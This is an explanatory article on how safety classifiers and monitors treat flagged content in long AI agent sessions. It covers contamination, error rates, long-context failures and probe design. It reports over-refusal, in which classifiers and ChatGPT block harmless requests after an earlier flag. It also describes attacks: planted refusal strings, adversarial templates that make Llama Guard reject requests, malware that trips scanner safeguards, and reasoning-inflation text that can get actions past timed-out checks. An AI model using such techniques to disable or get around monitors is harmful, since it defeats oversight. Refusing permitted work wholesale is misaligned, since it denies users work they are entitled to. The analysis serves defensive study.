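# How safety checks should treat flagged content in long AI agent sessions, and how they should recover

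## What do safety checks see while an agent works?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. At each step, the model reads its instructions and the record of what has happened so far, calls a tool such as a shell command or a web search, and receives the result. The loop continues until the task is finished, which can take hours. Agents write software, handle email and do research. Developers add safeguards, inside or outside the model, to detect or stop harmful use and harmful actions. Many safeguards are classifiers, which are automated systems, often smaller language models, that score text or actions for risk. When a score reaches a set threshold, the classifier raises a flag, which may cut off a response, block an action or bring in a person.

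When a safeguard mistakenly flags text in a short chat, the user usually loses one answer. In a long agent session, the flagged text can stay in the record, and safeguards may check it again at every later step. How much trouble this causes depends on where in the agent's loop each safeguard runs and how much of the record it checks.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own computer, handles a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Codex first assembles a list: general instructions, the available tools, the permissions for files and network, the working directory and, at the end, the user's request. It sends the list to the model, which returns a tool call, `cat README.md`, a shell command that prints the file. Codex runs the command, appends both the call and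 the file's text to the list, and sends the whole list to the model again. The model can then return more tool calls, which Codex handles in the same way. The cycle ends when the model returns a message to the user instead of a tool call. If the user then asks for a change to the diagram, Codex adds that message to the end of the same list and the loop starts again.

The transcript is the accumulated list. An action is a tool call, and a request is a call to the model. A turn covers everything between a user's message and the agent's closing reply, and can include hundreds of tool calls. A session covers all the turns.

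Codex avoids changing the earlier part of the transcript, so that each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. This lets the provider reuse its computation for the identical opening. Without that reuse, the computation needed to run the model would grow with the square of the session's length. Codex adds even a change of permissions as a new message at the end. A passage that enters at step 5 is therefore still in the request at step 300, unless something removes it. Compaction usually does this. Once the transcript passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list that stands in for the conversation so far.

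### Safeguards along the loop

The innermost safeguard is the model's own training to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well the model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, when the production classifiers are switched off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in one set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

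Classifiers on the text going into and out of the model form a second layer, and they can block requests that the model would answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested this on chemistry-related user questions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model refused 3.6% of the questions, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4% that it would have answered. The paper treats these extra blocks as false positives, so a second layer adds its own mistakes to those of the first.

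That early system used one classifier for the prompt and another that read only the answer. Attackers exploited this by getting the model to give harmful answers that look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which scores the prompt and then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model produces it, each time taking the preceding conversation into account. Anthropic paid people to attack both systems, and they found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old one and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, roughly half the rate. The improvement is probably due to reading the answer in context, although the new system also used a larger model to read the answers, and two vulnerabilities is a small count.

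In an agent session, a safety classifier may check far more than the user's latest message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks on Fable models cover everything the model reads, including memory, files, search results and content from connected services. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that the block can come before the model has written anything or partway through its answer. It also warns developers that benign security, biology and machine-learning work can trigger a block.

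Agents also need checks on what they are about to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier replaces the human who would otherwise approve each command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead unchecked, while shell commands, web fetches and other actions that could do more damage go to the classifier before they run. A separate probe scans tool results for prompt injection, which is instructions an outsider has planted in a web page or file to redirect the agent. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's context.

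OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the counterpart in Codex. The agent works in a sandbox that limits its file and network access, and a second agent decides whether it may step outside those limits. Actions that the sandbox already permits don't go to this reviewer. In both products, a denial goes back to the agent with a reason, so the denial becomes part of the record too. The agent may then look for a safer route.

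The outermost layer of checks covers more than a single session. OpenAI uses both detection after the fact and action against malicious users, and it makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. Its "safety context" system combines warning signs from separate conversations. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for unauthorised behaviour by the model itself. This monitor can pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex until the user has reviewed the action, but OpenAI notes that a task run through the API stops instead.

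### View, cadence and score

These safeguards differ in so many ways that a common description helps. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a check by three parts. Its view is the part of the transcript that it may read. Its cadence is the set of points at which it runs. Its scoring function turns the material in view at step *t* into a suspicion score σ*ₜ*. With a threshold θ, the first flag falls at

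*t*\* = min { *t* in the cadence : σ*ₜ* ≥ θ },

and if no score reaches the threshold there is no flag. Suppose a check runs at steps 2, 4, 6 and 8 and returns scores of 1, 3, 7 and 5. With a threshold of 7 the first flag comes at step 6, with a threshold of 3 it comes at step 4, and with a threshold of 8 it never comes. If the agent does something harmful at step 5, this check cannot respond before step 6, however good its scoring function is.

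The definition leaves room for a distinction that matters a great deal in long sessions, between what a check reads and what it judges.

| Check | Reads | Judges | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | The conversation up to the current token | Whether the exchange is harmful | On the prompt, then on each batch of output |
| Auto mode classifier | User messages and tool calls | The next action | Before each action outside the allow rules |
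| Auto mode probe | A tool result | Whether it contains an injection attempt | Before the result enters the agent's context |
| Codex Auto-review | A compact transcript, typically including tool outputs | One action that crosses the sandbox boundary | When the agent asks to cross |
| Astra misalignment monitor | The model's reasoning and actions | Whether the behaviour is unauthorised | On all tool-using work |

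The auto mode classifier reads back through the session but judges only one action. If the agent writes a script at one step and runs it at another, the command that runs the script reveals little, so the classifier has to read what the agent wrote earlier. It also needs the user's request, because "clean up old branches" does not authorise the agent to delete branches on a shared server. A different check could read the same history and judge whether the session as a whole looks harmful. That check may flag the session because of one bad passage from an hour ago, whatever the agent is doing now.

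Showing a safety check more of the session can make it less accurate. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and all tool results before the transcript reaches the auto mode classifier, so that neither the agent's justifications nor planted instructions can sway the verdict. When Anthropic put this material back, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, where the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. A version that was given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. Removing tool results also means that if the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. OpenAI, by contrast, typically shows its reviewer the relevant tool outputs.

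### Checks with and without memory

A stateless check judges the current message or action with no record of earlier ones. A stateful check's verdict also depends on earlier steps, because it either sees the transcript or keeps a separate record of risk. If three steps each have a risk score of 3 and the threshold is 5, a stateless check lets all three pass. A stateful check that adds up the scores reaches 6 at the second step and raises a flag. If it never subtracts anything from the total, it will also flag every later step, even those that score zero.

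The separate record can be very small. The production system of Cunningham and colleagues includes a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations. The probe carries a single running average from one token to the next, which keeps an isolated spike from causing a block. Auto mode counts denials and hands control to the user after three in a row or twenty in a session. Codex interrupts the turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews, so old denials eventually drop out of its count, whereas they stay in a session total. Providers can also keep state outside the check. After a refused request has moved to another model, Anthropic's interface can store, for about an hour, which model answered and send later requests in that conversation straight to it.

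"Stateless" also has a second use in this field. Bolin calls Codex's requests stateless because the server does not need to store the conversation between requests. But each request includes the transcript, so a classifier that reads the full request can still be stateful in the sense used here.

### What the error rates count

At a given threshold, a check's false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its recall is the share of harmful items it flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, auto mode had a false-positive rate of 0.4%, or about 40 wrongly blocked actions. Its fast first stage alone would have blocked about 850, but a slower second stage, which reasons before it decides, cleared most of them. The full system missed about nine of 52 real overeager actions (17%), for a recall of 83%. With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere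 from 70% to 91%.

Recall also depends heavily on the test set. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The rise from 83% to 89% doesn't show that the classifier improved, because the 83% was measured on overeager actions from real work, while the planted commands were meant to be obvious. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases, but on OpenAI's own test set.

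A lower threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful items score 9 and 6, and three harmless ones score 7, 3 and 2, the harmful item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect check has an AUC of 1 and a coin flip has 0.5. One of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested scored 0.96 on transcripts in which the user was the attacker, but only 0.52 on prompt injections, barely better than chance.

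These rates mean little unless the reader knows what is being counted. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer denied seven, so the approval rate is 99% for reviewed actions and 99.93% for all actions. Some of the seven denials may have been correct, so the denial rate is not a false-positive rate. The system of Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05% of production queries, a rate per request. Per-session figures look quite different. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one denial.

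Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap. If a check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a session with 25 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. With 100 actions the chance is 33%, and with 500 it is 87%. The errors are probably not independent, though. When a check rereads the same transcript, whatever caused the first error is still there, so one wrongful block may be followed by others.

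When a safety check reads earlier steps in a long session, old material can block new work. Anthropic, for example, tells users who return to a Fable model after a block that the safeguards may trip again if the original request is still part of the conversation. Leaving out earlier steps helps with this problem, but it also removes the evidence needed to detect a decomposition attack, in which someone splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless.

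## How does one flagged passage come to block everything after it?

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to audit a server. At step 40 the agent prints a long list of blocked internet addresses, and a classifier flags the list as possible hacking material. The developer gets an error and types "skip that, update the README instead". This message is harmless, but the program sends the whole transcript with each request, so the classifier checks the list again and the request fails. The next message fails for the same reason, even if it is only "hi". This is an example of contamination, in which flagged material that stays in a transcript causes a safeguard to block later harmless steps or judge them more harshly.

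A toy scoring rule makes the persistence easy to see. Suppose the classifier gives each passage a risk score *s*, and gives the whole request the score of its worst passage:

σ*ₜ* = max(*s*₁, …, *sₜ*).

With a threshold of 7, a list that scores 8 will trigger the check, and so will every later request that contains the list, because the maximum score cannot fall as passages are added. An average would fall to 4 after one message that scores 0. But an average would also let an attacker hide a harmful request in a large amount of harmless text, so developers have a good reason to want something closer to the maximum. Real classifiers are usually neural networks and follow neither rule exactly.

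Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* instructs developers who use Claude through its API to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered a refusal, or to clear the history, because otherwise the refusals will continue. Retrying the same request on the same model usually fails too. The API returns a refusal as a successful response, not an error, so a program that watches only for errors could keep resending a transcript that contains the flagged passage without anyone noticing. Some of those retries cost money, because Anthropic charges for requests to Fable models that its biology classifiers block before any output. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Each such retry includes the whole transcript, which can be long late in a session.

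The flagged passage can be hard to remove because Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, and the passage may not appear in the chat window. If it is in a saved memory or a project file that the agent loads at the start, a new conversation will contain it too.

### Three causes that look alike

A user who sees one refusal after another cannot easily tell what is causing them. The classifier may be rereading the old passage, as in the example. The model may be following its own earlier refusal, because a language model continues the text in front of it, and a transcript that already contains "I can't help with that" makes another refusal more likely. Or the provider may have stored a restriction outside the transcript, on the session or the account. Anthropic does use information about accounts. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, it mentions "account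 trust signals" among the things it considers to reduce false positives.

The causes respond differently to the same repairs.

| Cause | What carries the block forward | Effect of deleting the flagged passage | Effect of a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier rereads old text | The passage | Ends the block | Ends the block, unless the agent loads the passage again |
| The model follows its earlier refusal | The refusal | May not help if the refusal stays | Ends the block |
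| The provider has stored a restriction | A record on the provider's side | None | Ends a restriction on the session, but not one on the account |

The API response also helps developers tell whether a classifier or the model itself refused. When a classifier stops a response, Anthropic's API returns a special stop reason and usually names the policy category, such as cybersecurity. The model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text.

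Harmless old text can also block later actions. When Claude Code compacts a long session, it asks the model for a summary, and that request includes the words "Do NOT call any tools". *Permission for this action was denied by the Claude Code auto mode* (claudehowto, 2026) summarises a user's report that the auto mode classifier later treated this leftover line as a standing order from the user and denied legitimate tool calls. The user saw the same fault with two different models. This is a single report, but the error is understandable because the classifier is also meant to enforce limits that the user set earlier.

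A flagged passage can even disable another safety check. Before a risky command runs, Claude Code's auto mode sends the conversation to a classifier, and a separate safety filter on the API examines that request too. According to Anthropic's error guide for Claude Code, the filter may refuse the request because of something earlier in the conversation. The classifier then gives no verdict, and Claude Code denies the command. Claude Code tells the agent that the denial is not a judgement on the command and to continue with other tasks, because the same content would trip the filter on every retry.

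Before version 2.1.225, Claude Code sent the agent the same message for these refusals as for a genuine denial, and counted them towards the limit at which auto mode pauses. With a limit of three denials in a row, one old flagged passage could have paused auto mode after three commands that no classifier had judged.

### An experiment on later requests

DeVilling (2026), in *The Violation State*, tested whether a justified refusal affects unrelated requests later in the same conversation. The experiment ran on the ChatGPT website with GPT-5.1 on a single day in November 2025. In 30 conversations, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photograph from a property listing and asked ChatGPT to remove the white text. After ChatGPT refused, DeVilling asked for a new picture of the room that did not copy the original, and ChatGPT refused again. DeVilling then made five harmless requests, always in the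 same order: four for pictures (a modern kitchen, a cosy bedroom, a blue and gold abstract pattern, and a coffee cup), then one for a Python function to calculate mortgage payments. Ten control conversations contained only the five harmless requests.

ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 harmless image requests in the contaminated conversations (97%) and none of the 40 in the controls. It wrote the Python function every time. Each contaminated conversation included four image requests, so the 120 are not independent trials, but the result is just as clear when counted by conversation. All 30 contaminated conversations had at least three refusals, and no control had any.

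The experiment shows that the opening exchange blocked later images, but not whether the first refusal was the cause. The control conversations had neither the uploaded photograph nor a first refusal, so the photograph alone may have been enough to cause the later refusals. A third group, with the same photograph and a harmless question about it, would have tested this.

DeVilling offers two explanations. ChatGPT may set a flag on the session after a copyright violation and then reject every image request, or the image filter may read the whole conversation and mistake the new request for part of the old one. Four image requests did succeed, which fits poorly with a flag that blocks everything. But a filter that confused requests would probably refuse a coffee cup less often than a kitchen or a bedroom, which have more to do with a photograph of a room, and ChatGPT refused the cup in all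 30 conversations. The failure counts are too close to favor either explanation, since each of the four pictures failed in 28, 29 or 30 of the 30 conversations. Deleting the first exchange while keeping the conversation open would separate the two explanations much better, if the interface allowed it.

In 13 of the 30 conversations, the chat model told the user that the earlier requests had probably caused the block, and in four it suggested starting a new chat. ChatGPT also sometimes offered to create a clean version of the room and then refused when the user accepted. Both observations suggest that a separate filter caused the block, rather than the chat model following its own earlier refusals. But the model's explanations may have been guesses, since it may not have had access to the filter's reasons.

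DeVilling also reports that the effect did not fade over about ten minutes, but the evidence for this is weak. DeVilling groups all 120 requests by time since the trigger, yet notes that timing was not systematically recorded for the first 20 conversations. The refusals in the three time groups also add up to 117 instead of 116. These problems don't threaten the main contrast, but they leave little support for the conclusion that the block is either on or off, rather than based on a score that slowly declines.

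New conversations started without a block, even after the same person had deliberately committed dozens of violations. At least on that day, whatever caused the block was in the conversation, not the account. The study covers one researcher testing one product with one kind of violation in short chats. In an agent session, a filter has far more old material to recheck, but the flagged passage is a smaller share of the transcript, so the 97% figure cannot be applied to agents.

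### Complaints about blocked sessions

Users of coding agents have described much the same problem. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code had begun to block security researchers on tasks that had worked days before. One of them, Tim Becker, tried to resume several exploit-development sessions and got the same error each time. Even simple follow-up messages failed if earlier material in the conversation triggered the check, and researchers had to start over. Becker's case also shows that a saved transcript can become contaminated without changing, if the provider tightens its classifier.

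The complaints soon spread beyond security research. SC Media, summarising an article in The Register, reported more than 30 complaints on GitHub in April 2026 about Claude Code blocking apparently harmless work, including ordinary software development and structural biology. It linked the rise to a new classifier released with Claude Opus 4.7. In a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, users said every request was blocked, even when they were working on a web calculator. After Fable 5 launched in June, Claburn (2026) reported in The Register that customers were again having harmless questions refused (*It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*).

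A Claude Code user who maintains free add-ons for the product collected several of the GitHub reports in *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026). The people who filed them were loading firmware onto their own circuit boards, running routine audit commands on a server, or making their own software harder to attack. In one case, a single command that printed a 17,000-line blocklist was enough to trigger a block. After the first block, even a message that said only "ok" failed.

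The page attributes this to security-related vocabulary that builds up over a session until a harmless sentence pushes the total over the threshold. But a companion page from the same site, *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, rules out vocabulary as the cause of the June blocks because they affected everyday edits, a routine `git` command and "hi".

The two accounts need not conflict. In both, the latest message was harmless, so the explanation depends on what else was in the request. If the rest of the transcript was harmless too, rereading it probably doesn't explain the block, and a stored restriction or a fault in the classifier becomes more likely. The user reports rarely include enough of the transcript to tell.

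The complaints also can't show how common the problem is. The Register's count rose from two or three a month in mid-2025 to more than 30 in April 2026, but the number of Claude Code sessions over the same period is missing. The rise could come from a worse classifier, more users, or news coverage that prompted people to report problems they had previously put up with. Many people who lose a session never report it. The complaints do describe the failure in several kinds of work, and their descriptions agree with Anthropic's warning that refusals continue until the context changes.

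### How often the classifiers fire

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It had tuned them conservatively and expected them to catch some harmless requests. The figure also includes requests that the classifiers were right to stop, so it is not a false-positive rate. Because it is an average over very different users, a virologist could have been blocked in nearly every session, while someone who plans holidays with Fable may never be blocked.

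For biology, most of this was deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that it could release Fable 5 to everyone else without waiting for a more precise classifier. The blocked queries included a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless. Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks (cases in which a less capable model answers instead) fell by about 85%.

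That reduction applies only to biology. If biology had caused 40% of all fallbacks, for example, the total would have fallen by 34%. Cybersecurity matters more for users of coding agents, and Anthropic tells people who do cybersecurity work with Fable to expect high fallback rates. As of September 2026, Anthropic's list of the categories with the lowest false-positive rates includes biology, distillation (attempts to copy a model's abilities through its answers) and the development of frontier language models, but not cybersecurity.

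### What small error rates do to long sessions

Even a low error rate is a serious problem when one error can end a session. If a check wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless actions, and we again assume that the errors are independent, about 63% of harmless 200-action sessions will contain at least one flag (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

How much work is lost depends on what a flag does. If it costs only the flagged action, the agent completes 200 × 0.995 = 199 actions on average. If the first flag ends the session, the agent reaches action *k* only when the previous *k* − 1 actions have all passed, which has a probability of 0.995 to the power *k* − 1. Adding up these probabilities for all 200 actions gives the average number reached:

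(1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) / 0.005 ≈ 127.

Contamination can also lead the check to block only some of the later actions while the session continues. The table gives the average number of completed actions in each case. The middle row assumes that each action after the first flag has a 50% chance of failing.

| What the first false flag costs | 200 planned actions | 1,000 planned actions |
|---|---|---|
| One action, as does each later false flag | 199 | 995 |
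| That action and half of the later ones | 163 | 598 |
| That action and all later ones | 126 | 198 |

In the last row, a plan five times as long yields only slightly more than one and a half times the work. However long the plan, the agent averages at most 1/0.005 = 200 actions before the first flag. Halving the error rate would double that limit, while having each flag block only one action would remove it.

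Errors probably also cluster by user, because only some kinds of work resemble misuse, and this is another reason to doubt that they are independent. Suppose that the check never wrongly flags anything in 19 sessions out of 20, but wrongly flags 10% of actions in the other one. The average is still 0.5% per action, but only 5% of sessions now have a flag, instead of 63%. In that 5%, the first flag comes after about ten actions. A provider that looked only at the average would think the check worked well, even though an engineer who loads firmware all day would find the agent close to useless.

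This also affects how to read Anthropic's launch figure. If errors were independent and a typical session had 200 actions, a per-session rate of 5% would mean flagging about 0.026% of actions, roughly a twentieth of the rate in the example. If errors cluster, the per-session rate could still be 5% while the people affected have a much higher share of their actions flagged. Typical sessions may also be far shorter than 200 actions.

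### Planted triggers

An outsider can also cause false positives on purpose, in some cases without access to the agent, its account or the model. They can do this by putting text that trips a safeguard somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page, a shared document or a code file. When the agent fetches the text, it enters the transcript, and contamination causes later steps to be blocked too. This is a denial-of-service attack, meaning an attack that stops a service from working.

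For a time, a test feature in Claude made it easy for one passage to block a session. Anthropic had published a string of characters that always triggered a refusal, so that developers could check how their programs handled one. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026) compares it to the harmless file people use to test antivirus software. The post also describes a case in which someone put the string on a Wikipedia talk page that a scheduled agent visited. The session failed every time the agent fetched the page, and restarting could not help because each new session read the same page.

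*Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String* explains that in applications that replay the conversation, the refusals continued until someone removed the string from the history or reset the session. Frichette notes in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026.

Removing one known string does not close off the attack, since ordinary classifiers can be made to misfire too. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, searched automatically for short strings that make a safeguard reject harmless requests. Let *f* be the safeguard, with *f* = 1 for "unsafe", *u* a harmless user prompt and *t* the fixed template that a program wraps around it. The attacker looks for an altered template *t*′ such that

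*f*(*u* + *t*) = 0 but *f*(*u* + *t*′) = 1 for every harmless *u*.

The search starts from an openly harmful prompt. It then swaps and deletes pieces, keeping versions that still trigger the safeguard but are shorter and less like the original. Strings of about 30 characters that did not look obviously unsafe made Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, block over 97% of user requests.

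That result required access to the classifier's internal parameters and a way to alter the template on the victim's computer. In an agent session, an attacker can use a planted passage as *t*′ without breaking into the victim's computer, because the program sends the passage with every later request. The attacker still needs a string that works, and Zhang and colleagues tested prompts of at most 3,000 characters, far shorter than a long transcript.

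Other attacks exploit the model's own training to refuse. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) examines systems that look up documents before they answer, where a planted document can lead the model to treat an innocent question as dangerous. Because different models have learned similar rules about what to refuse, one document can work against several of them, so passing the blocked request to a second model may also fail.

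Malware authors have tried the idea against AI tools that inspect code. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* describes a malicious file containing text meant to trigger a model's safeguards. The model may be able to identify the malware, but the safeguard cuts off its answer first. If the scanner treats a missing answer as a clean result, the file passes. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) includes an assessment that conventional methods such as pattern matching still work on the file. The technique threatens systems that show a file to a language model first and don't separate the file's contents from their own instructions.

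The attack in *From Shield to Target* (2026) plants text that makes a safety model reason at great length, so it can delay an agent without causing a false positive. The text increased the safety model's token use by 13 to 63 times in isolated tests and slowed complete agent systems by up to 148 times. When several agents shared one safety model, a single document could delay all of them, and the effect persisted across coding sessions. In systems that let actions through when the safety check runs out of time or computing power, the attacker could also get past the check.

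## Does a long context make safety judgements less reliable?

Safety judgements can change as a session grows, even if no classifier has flagged anything in the transcript. Adding harmless text that is unrelated to the request may make the model refuse more or less often, and may make a classifier miss material it would catch in a short message. This differs from contamination, which starts with a flagged passage, but a user who loses a session may not be able to tell which problem caused it.

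### Refusals in padded agent tasks

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, measured the effect by adding filler to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to do harmful jobs with simulated tools. AgentHarm's public test set has 44 tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation. The researchers used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about the first tool to call, so that any failures would come from length, not difficulty. They also ran harmless tasks for comparison.

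The filler ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text, each about three-quarters of an English word). It consisted of random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles related to the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them. It was placed before the task, like a record of earlier work, or after it. The main results are for random tokens placed after the task.

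| Model | Context window (tokens) | Refusals of harmful tasks as filler grew | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to 10% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the window's limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
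| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest test |

The 10% figure for Grok comes from the paper's abstract, while the results section reports only that its refusal rate halved. Either way, the drop probably didn't make Grok more useful to an attacker, because its scores fell sharply on both harmful and harmless tasks between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may not reflect caution. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some refusals, and at 800,000 tokens GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate came back down while its scores kept falling.

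GPT-4.1-nano's scores on harmful tasks also depended on the kind of filler, and were best with fiction and worst with descriptions of other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok maintained their performance to longer context lengths when the filler came before the task than when it came after. An agent that works for hours on one request is closer to the second case, because its tool results accumulate after the task. Agents also sometimes refused only after calling a tool, when they may already have done part of the harm. For Grok, the share of these late refusals grew with context length.

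The filler contained no tool logs and little or no code, which make up much of a real agent transcript. The researchers also reached three of the four models through an intermediary service, so they could not rule out that a provider's filters caused some of the refusals.

### Newer models

All four models are now old, and newer measurements mostly show smaller losses when the harmful request is plainly worded. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, placed 100 openly harmful requests, one at a time, in up to 64,000 tokens of other text. The average share of safe responses across 15 models fell from 100% without the extra text to 95% with it. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%, but Gemini 3 Flash dropped to 55%.

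Tool use by itself seems to make models modestly less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 image-reading models harmful requests, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in or reading text. Every model's rate of failing to refuse was higher with the tools, by 5.7 percentage points on average. The rate rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4.

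Failures were also more common in runs with more tool calls. This is weak evidence that the accumulated text causes failures, because a model that is going to refuse would probably make fewer tool calls anyway. The researchers found stronger evidence in a second experiment, where failures fell by 7.6% on average when they repeated the original request and image just before the final answer.

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found the opposite effect when they had seven open-weight models complete up to 20 ordinary tasks before a harmful request. All seven became safer, by 9 to 52 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B behaved safely in 6% of cases when the harmful request came first and in 58% after 20 tasks, while the larger Gemma 4 model rose from 83% to 92%. The user's ordinary requests accounted for more of the gain than the agent's replies.

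The content of the surrounding text probably explains part of this disagreement. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), two Qwen models became far less likely to refuse a harmful request after reading a web page on the same topic, while an off-topic page had a much smaller effect. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses fell from nearly all at the start to about 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation, but pressure from the user also built up as the conversation grew longer. Testing only short prompts can therefore make an agent look either safer or less safe than it will be in a long session.

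### Why classifiers fail on long texts

The direction of the effect is clearer for classifiers. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 open safety classifiers, counting strict and lenient settings separately, on short harmful texts surrounded by harmless Wikipedia passages. Average recall fell from 76% at about 250 words to 25% at 32,000 words.

To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, the researchers then filled the same space with copies of the harmful text. Recall fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the original drop in recall came from the shrinking share of harmful material. Program code as filler reduced recall less than ordinary conversation did, but the average recall of six classifiers still fell from 84% to 49% with code.

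A small example shows how dilution works. Suppose a check scores each 100-token window of a text. Harmless windows score 1, and a harmful passage fills two windows that score 8 each. If the check averages all *n* windows, the result is

1 + 7 × 2/*n*.

With a threshold of 4, the check catches the passage in a 400-token text and misses it in a 1,000-token one.

Taking the maximum avoids this, because the passage scores 8 however long the text is. But every extra window adds another chance that harmless text will cross the threshold by accident. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 per window and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false flag across n windows is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

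| Length of text (tokens) | Average score with the harmful passage | Chance that the maximum flags a harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.5 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1.01 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.001 | 63% |

A developer could raise the threshold for long texts, but keeping the last figure at 0.1% would mean lowering the chance per window to 1 in 10 million. A threshold that strict would miss more real attacks.

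### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Both failures appeared in tests of Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and set the thresholds on short prompts. They then tested the probes on very long prompts, made by joining a request to whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the attack request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

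| Check | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximums | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest rolling average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
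| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The averaging probes missed nearly every long attack. The probe with 20 maximums caught them all but also flagged four in five harmless prompts, although a version with fewer maximums flagged only 7.8% of harmless prompts. Google DeepMind selected the highest rolling average, which is the highest weighted average of token scores in any ten-token window. With equal weights, a window with one token that scores 9 and nine that score 1 averages only 1.8, while a window of ten tokens that each score 8 averages 8.

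Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, partly because the data no longer fitted in the processors' memory. A language model used as the classifier also struggled with long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55% of the long attacks, compared with 11% of the short ones.

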